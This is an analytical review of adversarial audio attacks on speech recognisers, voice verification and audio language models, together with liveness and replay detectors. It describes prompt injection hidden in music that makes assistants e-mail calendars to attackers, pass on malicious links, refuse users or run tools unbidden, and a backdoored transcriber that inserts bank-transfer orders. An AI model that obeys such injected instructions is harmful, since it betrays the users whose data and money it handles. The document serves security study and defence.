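Occam succeeded with 10 of 10 sounds on each of five speech services, from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek, with the audio sent directly to the service rather than played over the air. The perfect score means little by itself, because the attack starts with audio of the command and so succeeds before making any changes. Five rival methods of the same type also scored 10 out of 10 on every service. Occam uses its queries to hide the command in another recording. After 30,000 queries per sound (10,000 on Google), that original recording was on average 14.4 decibels stronger than the perturbation, compared with 6.2 to 8.5 decibels for the rivals.

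Query fees are a small obstacle at these numbers. Liu, Yu and colleagues, in *When Evil Calls* (2022), put the cost of 300,000 queries with a ten-second clip at up to $1,200 on Google's service. At that price, 30,000 queries would cost about $120 and 1,500 about $6. But providers limit the number of queries, and a long run of nearly identical clips can set off their intrusion detection.

Liu and colleagues cut the number of queries to 1,500 with an attack called TAINT, which works in a harder setting. The attacker joins a video call and plays the sound into it. The call software compresses and filters the sound, and the computer at the other end plays it in a room with a voice assistant. When they sent sounds from earlier attacks through Zoom, most of the attacks failed with all ten sounds. Occam still worked, since it starts from the command, but its signal-to-noise ratio on Google's service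 was 9.4 decibels, against 15.3 without the call. TAINT reached 16.0. At each step, it tries a batch of small random variations and uses the transcripts to estimate how to change the sound.

*SMACK* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) adds no noise. It uses a generative model to vary the rhythm and pitch of a sentence while keeping the words and voice the same, and searches for a version that the recogniser transcribes as the attacker's phrase. It took 1,157 queries on average and succeeded 84.9% of the time across two open and three commercial recognisers, with the audio fed to them directly rather than played through the air. *PhantomSound* (2023) reports about 1,500 queries for targeted attacks and about 300 for untargeted ones.

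People still hear the original sentence in a SMACK example. Listeners who transcribed the examples got 4.7% of the words wrong, compared with 2.2% for untouched speech and 18.8% for examples made by Carlini and Wagner's method. But the attack worked more often when the original sentence was spelled or pronounced like the target phrase, so an attacker may have to look for a suitable sentence for each command. The audio is also audibly speech, which would be unremarkable from a television but odd from a music player.

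### When the service changes

Both routes depend on the target staying the same, because the attacker's queries reflect how the service behaved at the time. Attacks like Occam are especially vulnerable because they are designed to stop at the quietest sound that still works, and a small change to the model could make that sound fail. Yu and colleagues explicitly assume that the recognisers do not change.

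The 2021 paper by Zheng and colleagues gives some evidence that success against commercial services is fragile. FakeBob, an earlier attack on speaker-recognition services, had a 100% success rate on one commercial service. Zheng and colleagues tested it on services from Microsoft and the Chinese company Jingdong, using 200 sounds in each of four tests, and 4 of the 800 worked. They think Microsoft had probably upgraded its system, but they could not inspect it, and an upgrade at Microsoft would not explain the failures at Jingdong.

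*Devil's Whisper* (2020) reported that its attack succeeded with nearly all commands on most services. Another group later reported that the attack failed on updated versions of Siri. When that group reran it on speech-to-text services, it worked for 5 of 10 commands on Google's and 8 of 10 on Microsoft's. Updates are only one possible reason for the lower success rates, since the rerun used different commands and the group had a competing method.

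A difference between the recognisers in the service and the device could have the same effect as an update. *Devil's Whisper* noted that Amazon seemed to be an exception to the assumption that the two share a recogniser. Two years later, however, Liu and colleagues used Amazon's service to build sounds that worked well on an Echo. Amazon may have made the two recognisers more similar in the meantime, or the sounds may have contained enough of the spoken command to work on either.

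### Tests on devices and tests on recordings

Some experimenters played their sounds directly to the assistant. Others recorded the sounds with a phone or tablet and sent the file to a speech recogniser, which skips the wake-word check and any cleanup the device does on its microphone signal.

| Attack | What picked up the sound | Distance | What counts as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
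| *Devil’s Whisper* | Google Home, Echo, Google Assistant, Cortana | 5 cm to 2 m assumed | Command runs at least twice in up to 30 plays | 98% of commands |
| NI-Occam, Zheng and colleagues | First-generation Echo | 15 cm | Right command within 3 plays | 4 of 10 |
| NI-Occam, Zheng and colleagues | Siri, iFlytek, Cortana and Google Assistant on phones | 15 cm | Right command within 3 plays | 4 to 6 of 10 |
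| TAINT, Liu and colleagues | Third-generation Echo | Up to 0.5 m | Right command on the first play | 7 or 8 of 10 |
| TAINT, Liu and colleagues | Third-generation Echo | Up to 0.5 m | Right command within 3 plays | 10 of 10 |
| TAINT, Liu and colleagues | iPad, file sent to IBM's service | Up to 0.5 m | Right transcript | 9 or 10 of 10 |
| *CommanderSong* | iPhone, file sent to Kaldi | 1.5 m | Apparently the share of words transcribed correctly | 60% to 96% |
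| Yu and colleagues | Four phones, recordings sent to recognisers | 0.5 to 2 m | Recogniser gives the attacker's result | 57% falling to 30% |

The 98% figure from *Devil's Whisper* is the one most likely to mislead, because the paper counted a command if at least one of its sounds worked twice in 30 plays. If the plays were independent, a sound that worked on one play in ten would pass that test about 82% of the time. The figure therefore shows that the attackers could find some sound for almost any command they chose, but little about how often that sound would work. It is still a real result on real devices, because each sound also had to contain the wake phrase that starts the assistant.

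The two results for the Echo differ a lot, and the tests differed in several ways. Liu and colleagues made 1,500 queries per sound to Amazon's own service, while Zheng and colleagues made none. Liu and colleagues also used an Echo two generations newer, played the sounds through a sound bar instead of a small portable loudspeaker, and replaced some commands that the Echo did not respond to.

The longer-range tests used Google Assistant on an iPhone, in a meeting room and a bedroom, with two loudspeakers. Adding up the reported counts gives 32 of 40 sounds that worked on the first play at half a metre, 23 of 40 at 1 metre and 18 of 40 at 1.5 metres. Within three plays, the totals were 40, 38 and 29. In a living room, the television would often be more than 1.5 metres from the smart speaker.

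Background speech reduced the attack's success rate far more than distance did. The experimenters kept the attack quieter than the surrounding sound so that it wouldn't stand out. With a television programme playing or a volunteer reading aloud in the bedroom, only 1 of the 10 attack sounds worked on the first play at half a metre, 2 or 3 worked within three plays, and all ten worked within ten plays. An attacker can therefore make up for a noisy room by repeating the sound, although someone in the room would presumably notice the repetition.

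The 96% that *CommanderSong* reports for phone recordings appears to be the share of a command's words that Kaldi got right, as in its over-the-line tests, rather than the share of plays that produced the whole command. The songs were only 1.3 to 1.7 decibels stronger than the sound the attack added to them. About 65% of the people surveyed noticed something abnormal in these versions, though nobody identified a word of the command.

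SMACK's decline with distance looks less severe next to ordinary speech. At 2 metres, recognisers correctly transcribed 56.7% of 117 unaltered speech clips, so SMACK's 30% success rate is about half that figure. In the same tests, the success rates of two older attacks that add noise fell to 4.7% and 12.8% at that distance. Yu and colleagues attribute SMACK's advantage to its larger changes, because a shift in pitch or rhythm survives echoes better than a pattern that depends on individual audio samples.

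All the devices tested are now old. The tests with known dates ran between 2018 and 2023, and none of them involved the newer Alexa+. These results are therefore weak evidence about current assistants, especially any that use an audio language model instead of a separate speech recogniser.

### How much ten successes prove

Most of the device results come from tests of ten sounds each, so an attack's true success rate could be well below 100% even if all ten sounds worked. An attack that works 80% of the time would succeed on all ten in about one test in nine ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$).

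The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For $n$ trials with an observed success rate $\hat{p}$, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. When every trial succeeds, $\hat{p}$ is 1 and the lower end simplifies to $n/(n + z^2)$. For ten trials, that is $10/13.84$, or 72%. So "10 of 10" is compatible with an attack that fails more than a quarter of the time.

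Middling scores are even less informative. The confidence interval runs from 17% to 69% for 4 successes in 10, and from 31% to 83% for 6 in 10, so the difference between the Echo and Siri in the NI-Occam tests could easily be chance. The gap between 4 of 10 and 10 of 10 on the two Echos is less likely to be chance, since the interval for 10 of 10 starts at 72%, just above the 69% where the interval for 4 of 10 ends. But the tests differed in too many other ways to attribute that gap to the attack alone.

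Liu and colleagues tested the Echo with five video-call programs, and all 50 sounds worked within three plays. These trials were not independent, because they reused a small set of commands in one room with one loudspeaker. A command that the Echo recognises easily therefore counts five times. Pooling the trials as if they were independent would raise the lower end of the confidence interval to 93%, which overstates the certainty. The interval also covers only chance, not the possibility that the attack would do worse in another house.

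### Passing as an enrolled person

Attacks on speaker verification try to make the system attribute a voice to the wrong person, and the words can stay the same. Occam also succeeded 10 times out of 10 against speaker recognition services from Microsoft and Jingdong, using about 10,000 queries per target, with the audio submitted directly rather than played over the air. As with commands, it starts from a sound that already works, here a recording of the victim's voice. An attacker who has such a recording could often replay it, so the adversarial version is useful mainly because people nearby hear someone else talking.

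SMACK does not need a recording of the victim. It had a 99.2% success rate, with 848 queries on average, against two open systems in which Yu and colleagues had enrolled five people. But the attack relied on the confidence scores those systems returned, which a company could hide. Most of the systems in these tests also accepted any sentence from the speaker. Requiring a fixed phrase would limit what the attacker can play, although Occam succeeded against one such system from Microsoft.

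The clearest over-the-air result on smart speakers comes from *Pushing the Practicality of Black-Box Audio Attacks against Speaker Recognition Models*. Its attack trains a stand-in model on samples that the paper calls parrot speech, then uses that model to build sounds meant to fool the real one. Played through the air to an Apple HomePod, an Amazon Echo and a Google Home, the sounds succeeded 47.9% to 58.3% of the time. When the sounds were fed to open-source models directly as files, the rate was 45.8% to 80.8%, so some of those models were harder to fool than the commercial devices.

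## Attacks on assistants built on audio language models

The attacks described so far try to cause a wrong transcript or a wrong voice match. With an audio language model, the attacker can try to control the assistant's response. If that response contains a call to a tool, such as e-mail or a calendar, the software around the model carries out the call.

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker plants an instruction in material that the model should only treat as data. For example, someone might ask an assistant to name a song on the radio that an attacker has altered to make the model e-mail the person's calendar to a stranger. The model receives the request and the song as one sequence of numbers, and nothing in that sequence reliably marks the song as something to analyse rather than obey.

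In a jailbreak, by contrast, the attacker is usually the user, who wants the model to produce forbidden content. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) reports average jailbreak success rates of 60% to 78% across five models, using perturbations hidden in harmless recordings such as weather queries. Prompt injection is the larger worry for the owner of a smart speaker, because the attacker is someone other than the owner.

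### Sound or transcript

A language model can receive speech in two ways. In a cascade, a separate recogniser transcribes the speech and the language model works from the text. In an end-to-end design, a network converts the sound into a form the language model takes in directly.

The Echo's Alexa+ runs on large language models, but it is still unclear which of the two designs it uses. The clearest end-to-end examples are on other devices. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names Google's Gemini Live on Pixel phones and treats smart speakers as a likely next step.

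Cascaded assistants, which transcribe speech before passing it to a language model, are also vulnerable. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), the attackers tampered with a speech model during training so that it added a bank-transfer instruction to the transcript whenever one chosen person spoke. All four agents that received these transcripts made harmful transfers. An attacker with only a loudspeaker cannot tamper with training, but an agent would presumably respond the same way if a sound from a television had added the instruction to the transcript.

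An end-to-end design also makes an attack harder to trace. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) concerns models that listen and talk at the same time. These models process and act on everything from an always-open microphone without producing a transcript to inspect. An attacker can also plant something early in a conversation and use it later.

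### AudioHijack on 13 open models

AudioHijack, an attack by Chen, Wang and their co-workers, alters a recording so that the model's response contains words the attacker chose. If those words form a tool call, the software runs it. If they form a sentence agreeing to a task, the model tends to continue as though the user had asked for it.

The attacker does not know what the user will ask. Over-the-air attacks on recognisers deal with unknown rooms by averaging over many of them, and AudioHijack averages over many requests instead. It looks for an altered recording $\hat{x}$, close to the original, that minimises

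$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim \mathcal{C}}\Big[\, \ell\big( M(\hat{x}, c),\; r \big) \Big]$$

where $M$ is the model, $c$ is a request drawn from a collection $\mathcal{C}$, $r$ is the response the attacker wants, and $\ell$ is small when the model's output is close to $r$. A further term pushes the model to give the recording more weight than the request. On Voxtral-Mini, a small model from the French company Mistral, recordings built for a single request worked on 18% to 65% of other requests, depending on the aim. Recordings built for many requests stayed above 77%.

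The main test covered ten target responses and 13 open models with at most nine billion parameters each. The experimenters tried each altered recording with 100 requests not used to build it, for a total of 13,000 trials. Three other language models judged whether the assistant had misbehaved as intended. Averaged over the models, the success rate was between 84% and 94% for the five kinds of misbehaviour that need no tools, such as refusing the user's request or passing on a malicious link.

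SpeechGPT was the exception, at 15% to 42%. It reduces all sound to a vocabulary of 1,000 units, which probably leaves an attacker little room for fine adjustment.

Three of the models could use tools, and the experimenters gave them web search, file download, calendar and e-mail tools. Average attack success ranged from 79% to 96%. The hardest attack was to make the model read the calendar and then e-mail its contents to the attacker, which worked in 95% of trials on Ultravox, 83% on Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and 59% on Voxtral-Mini. Voxtral-Mini produced the attacker's words in 89% of trials, but it often asked the user to confirm before sending the e-mail.

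AudioHijack also succeeded less often when the altered audio was a small share of the model's input. With one altered 15-second stretch, its success rate on the smallest model fell from 97% in a one-minute recording to 58% in a ten-minute one. An attacker who speaks briefly in a long meeting would therefore have a lower success rate than the headline figures.

The attack disguises its changes as a room's natural echo. The paper reports signal-to-noise ratios of 28.6 to 30 decibels, which would make the changes far quieter than the over-the-air perturbations described earlier. But these ratios are relative to a copy of the recording with echo already added, so they leave out the change made by adding that echo. The paper involved no human subjects, so its claim that users won't notice rests on computed measures of quality. A listener who knows the song might notice that it sounds as if it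 was recorded in a different room.

### Files sent to Microsoft and Mistral

AudioHijack is a white-box attack, so it needs the model's weights (its learned parameters). To test it on commercial services, the researchers built recordings against open models and sent them as files to three hosted models. Two were hosted versions of models they had attacked locally. The third, Voxtral Small, was a harder case because it shares its audio-processing part with Voxtral-Mini but has a different, larger language model.

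| What the attacker wanted | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model claims it cannot hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Model refuses the user's request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Model states a chosen falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Model passes on a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Model adopts a chosen character | 53% | 71% | 55% |
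| Model uses a tool without permission | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The experimenters measured these rates on recordings that had already worked on the local model, selecting 50 for each kind of misbehaviour. Untested recordings would do somewhat worse. The transfer to commercial systems is also less surprising than it sounds, because Microsoft and Mistral had published the same or closely related models. Voxtral Small is better evidence of transfer between models, and its results suggest that a shared audio component is enough for much of the attack to transfer. These results don't show that AudioHijack would work on the assistant of a company that has released no similar model.

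The experimenters had also supplied the tools, so a success meant that the hosted model called a tool in a test configuration, not that a real customer lost data.

Chen and colleagues report no experiment in which a loudspeaker played the sound and a microphone picked it up, and they say they did not examine complete devices or platforms. The echo-like disguise might make the attack more robust in a room, but they designed it to fool listeners, and a real room would add its own echoes. Futurism opened its account of the work with a hijacked smart speaker, a scenario the researchers had not tested.

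The researchers informed both companies. According to Futurism, Microsoft told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that the study relied on "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself" and that the company offers developers tools for adding further protection. Microsoft's description of the test is fair, but its response leaves the protection to whoever builds the product. Mistral did not reply to the magazine.

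### Defences tried against AudioHijack

A written warning about injected commands, with examples, lowered the attack's success by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. Asking the model to check its own response against the user's request caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless responses. This check did particularly badly when the attack only made the model refuse a request, since a refusal looks harmless.

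The team also tried masking parts of the audio and checking whether the model's output changed sharply, as it might for a fragile adversarial example. This method had an equal error rate of 21% to 36%, which is too high for a household product.

The best detector measured how much attention the model gave to the recording compared with the request. It caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. If half the test cases were attacks, it flagged about 2% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a household that makes twenty requests a day would get roughly one false alarm every two or three days. An adaptive attack that drew less of the model's attention to the recording cut detection to 69%, while its success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points.

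### From a laptop to a phone

Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, tested attacks played aloud. They attacked Qwen2-Audio, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with full access to its weights. They built short noises, not hidden in song or speech, that made the model output a wake phrase, either alone or with an order to delete calendar events or send money.

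When researchers fed the noises to the model as files, it output all three phrases exactly in every run. They then played a noise through an HP Chromebook's loudspeaker, recorded it on an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to the model. A noise that had not been prepared for playback never worked.

The preparation consisted of randomly shifting the sound in time, adding noise and removing random frequency bands during optimisation. Removing frequency bands mattered most, and no version without it succeeded. This may be because the laptop, the room and the phone each weaken some frequencies, and training with missing bands keeps the attack from depending on any one band. Training with time shifts and missing bands gave a success rate of 70%, and adding noise to the training raised it to 100%.

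Unlike most of the attacks on older recognisers, this one used no simulated rooms. Qwen2-Audio is a newer model that takes its audio component from OpenAI's Whisper, and it may be easier to fool with played-back audio than the older recognisers are. The phone may also have been close to the laptop, but the paper gives no distance, room size or noise level.

Each success rate, including the 100%, comes from ten runs of the model with different random seeds. The seeds change how the model picks its words but not the sound it receives, so ten successes may all come from a single recording, and they don't show how often a second playback would work. In the playback tests where the paper names the phrase, it is the wake phrase alone.

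The attack counted as a success if the phrase merely appeared in the model's output. Qwen2-Audio was not connected to a calendar or bank account, and Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out real wake-word detection and password checks. The result is closer to forging a transcript than to triggering tool calls, as AudioHijack did, but of the two attacks, only this one worked over the air.

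The recorded noises were also fragile. Changing the sample rate by 20% in either direction stopped them completely, although the original files still worked after the same change. Compressing the recording with EnCodec, a neural network that encodes sound compactly, stopped them at every setting. A product that compresses speech on its way to a server might therefore block such an attack by accident, until an attacker included the compression in the optimisation. Even when told to ignore background noise, the model still produced the wake phrase every time.

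A second attack aimed only to stop the model from recognising speech correctly. The experimenters optimised noise on 100 clips of speech and tested it on 2,000 clips. Qwen2-Audio's word error rate, measured against its own transcripts of the clean clips, was 55% with this noise and 21% with random noise of similar loudness. Carlini and Wagner had left open whether one perturbation could work on many utterances, and it apparently can, at least for spoiling a command. The noise also disrupted the model when played through the laptop, in a smaller test with 25 clips.

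### Instructions spoken over the user

An attacker may not need the weights, because an audio language model that follows spoken instructions may also follow those of a stranger. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, mixed disguised speech into a user's request. Some of it was too high-pitched for people to hear, some sounded like noise, and some was ordinary speech the user was unlikely to understand, for instance because it was in a foreign language.

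The researchers tested 11 models in a simulated environment that recorded which tools each one tried to use. Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the injected instruction 69.1% of the time on average. The group also reports successful over-the-air attacks on a commercial phone with a built-in assistant from Doubao, a Chinese AI brand, but describes its physical tests as evidence from particular cases. These tests are closer to an attack on a smart speaker in a living room than AudioHijack's file uploads are, though a phone is usually much closer to its user than a speaker is.

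### When the sound is supposed to come from a loudspeaker

If a smart speaker only takes commands, liveness detection is as useful with an audio language model as with an older recogniser.

Liveness checks are harder to use when the assistant's job includes listening to media. AudioHijack's scenarios include online videos, music clips and meetings with several participants. A person who asks for a summary of a video or the name of a song wants the assistant to accept sound from a loudspeaker, so a check that rejected it would break the feature. When the audio arrives as a file or through meeting software, there may be no signal from a microphone in the room for the check to examine.

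Applying the liveness check only to the command does not solve this. In the song example, a live person makes the request, so even a perfect check accepts it. The model then analyses the altered song, which never had to pass as a live command, and produces the attacker's tool call.

A designer could cut off the assistant's access to e-mail and payments while it analyses media. That would block the calendar theft, but not a false answer or a malicious link. It would also interfere with legitimate requests such as "summarise this meeting and send it to my team". Requiring confirmation before a risky action is a compromise, and it is what held Voxtral-Mini to 59%.

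Liu, Li and their co-workers propose checking whose voice carries the instruction. Their defence separates overlapping sounds and tests whether the voices match, without a stored sample of the user's voice. It reached up to 96% detection accuracy, but raised more false alarms when many people were talking. Because it looks for a second voice, it may miss AudioHijack, which can hide an instruction in music that contains no voice.

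## Detecting a loudspeaker with one microphone

The simplest liveness check analyzes audio the smart speaker has already recorded, so it needs no extra hardware. It can work only if a loudspeaker changes speech in ways that are still measurable after the sound has crossed a room.

### What a loudspeaker does to speech

A person's vocal cords produce a tone with a series of overtones, and the throat, mouth and lips strengthen some of these and weaken others. The tone is usually 85 to 180 hertz for men and 165 to 255 hertz for women. The vocal tract adds no frequencies below this tone, so a voice has very little energy under about 80 hertz.

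In a loudspeaker, a coil pushes a diaphragm back and forth inside an enclosure, and the enclosure vibrates too. Designers usually place this vibration in the sub-bass range, from 20 to 80 hertz, where people feel it more than they hear it. Speech from a loudspeaker can therefore contain low-frequency energy that didn't come from the talker's mouth.

A small loudspeaker also loses some of the voice's own bass. A diaphragm playing a 30-hertz tone pushes the air a hundredth as often as one playing 3,000 hertz, so each push must deliver a hundred times the energy to produce the same power. A phone's diaphragm is too small to do that. Cheap loudspeakers add distortion too, because their designers favour volume over fidelity.

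People breathe out as they talk, especially on sounds like "p", and a microphone close to the mouth records the burst of air as a thump. A loudspeaker moves air back and forth without blowing any of it at the microphone.

A replayed voice also carries traces of having been recorded twice. The attacker's microphone picks up the voice and the echoes of the room where the person spoke, and the smart speaker then records both again in its own room. Synthetic speech and most adversarial examples lack the first recording, so a check that looks for its traces would miss them.

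### Sub-bass and breath

Blue, Vargas and Traynor based a detector on the enclosure's vibration in *Hello, Is It Me You're Looking For?* (2018). The University of Florida Research Foundation's *Method and apparatus for differentiating between human and electronic speaker*, a patent that names the same three people as inventors, describes the steps. The software first corrects for the microphone's own frequency response, brings every recording to the same volume and filters out background noise. It then cuts the command into slices of a tenth of a second, keeps only the frequencies from 20 to 250 hertz, and computes for each slice

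$$B = \frac{E_{\text{sub-bass}}}{E_{20\text{–}250\,\text{Hz}}}$$

which is the sub-bass share of the energy in that range. After discarding outliers, such as a slice in which somebody knocked on the table, it takes the median and compares it with a threshold.

Limiting the range to 250 hertz means that a loudspeaker's missing bass also raises $B$. Suppose a live voice has 10 units of energy in the sub-bass and 90 in the rest of the range, so $B$ is 0.10. If a small loudspeaker doubles the sub-bass energy and halves the rest, $B$ rises to 20/65, or 0.31.

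The inventors recorded four men and four women speaking eight phrases, and replayed the recordings through eight commercial loudspeakers, including two televisions, a sound bar and a laptop. In a quiet bedroom, the detector caught all 547 loudspeaker samples and wrongly rejected 1 of the 58 live ones. In an office with conversations and white noise at 50 decibels, it accepted 4.3% of the loudspeaker samples and rejected 5% of the live ones. At the noisy-room threshold, it also caught ten commands that other researchers had garbled so that people could not understand them, because the check does not depend on the words.

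The inventors blame the noise filter for the extra errors in the office. Women's voices have weaker bass than men's, and the filter removed it along with the noise, which raised the sub-bass share. In a home, the device would refuse women more often than men.

These figures are encouraging but rest on few live samples. The Wilson interval for 1 refusal in 58 samples is 0.3% to 9%, and it would be wider if it accounted for all 58 coming from eight people. The inventors also seem to have chosen the thresholds using the same samples on which they report results, and the patent does not give the distance between the loudspeaker and the microphone.

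Breath, by contrast, is evidence of a live person. Shiota and others proposed using pop noise, the short low-frequency bursts caused by breath, as a sign of liveness, and VoicePop applied the idea to phones. A detector can look for these bursts and check that they occur on sounds that release air. But breath reaches only a short distance. A smart speaker two metres away receives the speech without the breath, so a breath check would reject its owner's live speech as well as speech from a television.

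### Summarising the whole spectrum

Other detectors use the shape of the whole spectrum instead of one physical sign. They usually summarise it as a cepstrum, which software computes from the same rescaled energy values, one for each frequency, that a speech recogniser computes. As Abdullah and colleagues describe it, the software takes the logarithm of these values, uses a cosine transform to express the resulting curve as a sum of waves, and keeps the components that carry most of the information.

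Researchers on replay often measure the energy with a constant-Q transform instead, and call the result constant-Q cepstral coefficients, or CQCC. An ordinary Fourier transform divides the spectrum into bands of equal width. A 25-millisecond slice gives bands about 40 hertz wide, which is too coarse to separate a man's voice from the vibration of an enclosure just below it. The constant-Q transform instead keeps the ratio

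$$Q = \frac{f}{\Delta f}$$

fixed, where $f$ is the centre of a band and $\Delta f$ is its width. With a $Q$ of 20, the band at 100 hertz is 5 hertz wide and the band at 5,000 hertz is 250 hertz wide. The software needs longer slices to get that precision at the low end.

A detector then compares the features $X$ with two statistical models, one trained on live speech and one on replayed speech. Its score is

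$$s(X) = \log p(X \mid \text{live}) - \log p(X \mid \text{replay})$$

and it accepts the command if the score is above a threshold.

The organisers of the ASVspoof 2017 challenge recommended this method as the baseline. ASVspoof is a series of public competitions in detecting fake or replayed voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes the 2017 edition as devoted entirely to replay. The recordings came from 26 playback devices, ranging from phones to studio loudspeakers, and 25 recording devices, in places such as bedrooms, offices and canteens. Entrants trained their detectors on one part of the data, then classified 1,298 live recordings and 12,008 replays.

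The CQCC baseline had an equal error rate of 23%. The same kind of statistical model had a rate of 25.5% with the cepstral features that speech recognisers use, so CQCC's finer low-frequency bands did not help much. Entrants' equal error rates ranged from 6.7% to 45.6%. The best entry combined three models, two of them neural networks.

### Void and the spread of power

The 2017 entrants only had to minimise errors, but a product also has to answer quickly. For *Void* (2020), Ahmed, Kwak and colleagues asked speech recognition engineers at a large company about their requirements. The engineers wanted an equal error rate of about 10% or lower and typically would not consider anything that added 100 milliseconds of delay.

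The group's detector, also called Void, starts by adding up the power at each frequency over the whole command. It then works out how the total builds up from low frequencies to high ones. With $P(j)$ as the power in band $j$ out of $k$ bands, the share accumulated by band $i$ is

$$C(i) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{i} P(j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} P(j)}$$

In the Void paper's example, about 70% of a live voice's power was below 1,000 hertz, while the same share of a phone loudspeaker's power was spread up to about 4,000 hertz. The curve of cumulative power against frequency rises steeply and then flattens for the voice, but is closer to a straight line for the phone. Void measures this difference with a correlation coefficient $\rho$, which is 1 for a perfectly straight line, and with the coefficients of a fitted quadratic curve.

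For example, a live voice might have 70, 20, 7 and 3 units of power in four frequency bands. The cumulative shares of its power are then 0.70, 0.90, 0.97 and 1.00, and $\rho$ is 0.93. If a phone plays the same words with 30, 25, 25 and 20 units, the cumulative shares are 0.30, 0.55, 0.80 and 1.00, and $\rho$ is almost exactly 1.

Good loudspeakers spread power much as a voice does, so this measure isn't enough to detect them. But they showed fewer sharp peaks at low frequencies than live speech did, so Void also counts the peaks and records where they lie. It adds the power values up to 5,000 hertz and a short cepstral summary, for 97 numbers in all. A support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two sets of examples, uses these numbers to classify the speech as live or replayed. On the group's server, Void took 0.035 seconds and about 2 megabytes of memory, compared with 0.27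 seconds and 304 megabytes for one of the neural networks from the winning 2017 entry.

Ahmed and colleagues tested Void on 10,209 commands from 120 people and nearly 245,000 replays of them. They used 15 loudspeakers, including a television, and placed the microphones at distances of about 15, 130 and 260 centimetres. The overall equal error rate was 0.3%, and it stayed under 1% at every distance. Void also caught 90.2% of synthetic speech samples played through four loudspeakers, though they call this result preliminary because all the speech imitated one voice.

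The test may have made the task easier than it would be in a home. The group recorded the live commands on two phone models, and the replays on 12 phones and laptops in a lab that about 100 employees shared. A classifier could learn some of the differences between those recording conditions and appear to tell a mouth from a loudspeaker.

On the ASVspoof 2017 recordings, Void's equal error rate was 11.6%, nearly forty times its rate on the group's own recordings, even though the group had retrained it on the challenge's training data. At that rate, a household that gives twenty commands a day would have about two of them wrongly refused. Adding the recogniser's cepstral features lowered the error rate to 8.7%, within the engineers' limit. Studio loudspeakers were the hardest to catch, and Void missed about one in five replays from one Genelec model. A hacked television is unlikely to sound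 that good, but an attacker who brings a loudspeaker into the room could choose a better one.

### What the newer challenges test

Replay has had less attention in ASVspoof since 2017. The 2019 edition had a logical access track, for synthetic speech sent straight to the system, and a physical access track, for replay. The organisers simulated the rooms for the replay track in 2019 and used recordings from real rooms in 2021.

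ASVspoof 5, the latest edition, appears to have no replay track. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a company's paper about its own detector, describes 16 attacks in the evaluation set, including synthetic speech, converted voices and adversarial filters. The organisers also passed the recordings through telephone lines, Bluetooth and compression, but the paper does not mention a loudspeaker playing to a microphone across a room. It quotes equal error rates between 0.38% and 0.79% for four commercial detectors on this data. Those rates measure how well the detectors tell synthetic voices from real ones, so they do not show how well a smart speaker could recognise a television.

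Researchers still use the older replay data. *Lightweight Resolution-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection via Cross-Scale Attention and Consistency Learning* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 5.09% on the 2019 replay track, but this is for the development set, which entrants normally use for tuning, and the evaluation set is harder. At its own decision threshold, the detector rejected 12% of live recordings and accepted 3% of replays, which would be a poor balance for a household.

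ReMASC, a 2019 collection of 9,240 live and 45,472 replayed recordings from 55 people, is closer to the smart speaker's situation. *Impact of Microphone Array Mismatches to Learning-based Replay Speech Detection* (2025) lists ReMASC's settings as one outdoor location, two enclosed spaces and a moving vehicle. The collectors captured speech with two microphones, replayed it through four devices of varying quality, and recorded everything on four microphone arrays like those in smart speakers. According to *Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection using Acoustic Maps* (2026), ReMASC is still the only public collection of its kind with synchronised recordings from several microphones.

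### New rooms and new loudspeakers

Detectors do worse in conditions that were missing from their training. Ahmed and colleagues tested this by training Void on 20 men and one loudspeaker model. With 20 different men and the same loudspeaker, it caught every replay. It caught 82.1% with 20 women and two new loudspeakers, and 93.2% with men and three new loudspeakers.

The equal error rates in the same tests look much better, at 4.8% for the women and 3.1% for the men. But researchers compute an equal error rate by choosing the threshold that balances false accepts and false rejects on the test recordings themselves, while a smart speaker in use has to keep the threshold it came with. In the test with women, Void accepted about 18% of the replays at its existing threshold, nearly four times the equal error rate.

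Ahmed and colleagues also replayed their commands in the common areas of an office building, and Void caught 96.2% of nearly 120,000 replays. The location was new, but at least three of the five loudspeakers had been used in the earlier tests. The test also contained no live speech, so a detector that refused everything would have scored 100%, and the result does not show how many real commands Void would have refused there.

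In the clearest independent test of Void, Meng, Li and colleagues (2022) rebuilt it and ran it on their own indoor recordings and on part of ReMASC. They used it as a comparison for the multi-microphone detector that is the main subject of their paper, *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity*.

| Detector and recordings | Loudspeakers | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-bass, quiet room | 8 | Not stated | Refused 1.7% of live speech, accepted no replays |
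| Sub-bass, noisy office | 8 | Not stated | Refused 5% of live speech, accepted 4.3% of replays |
| CQCC, ASVspoof 2017 | 26 | Varied | Equal error rate 23% |
| Void, its designers' own recordings | 15 | 0.15 to 2.6 m | Equal error rate 0.3% |
| Void, ASVspoof 2017 | 26 | Varied | Equal error rate 11.6% |
| Void, rebuilt by Meng and colleagues, their own recordings | 14 | 0.6 to 2.4 m | 98.8% of decisions correct |
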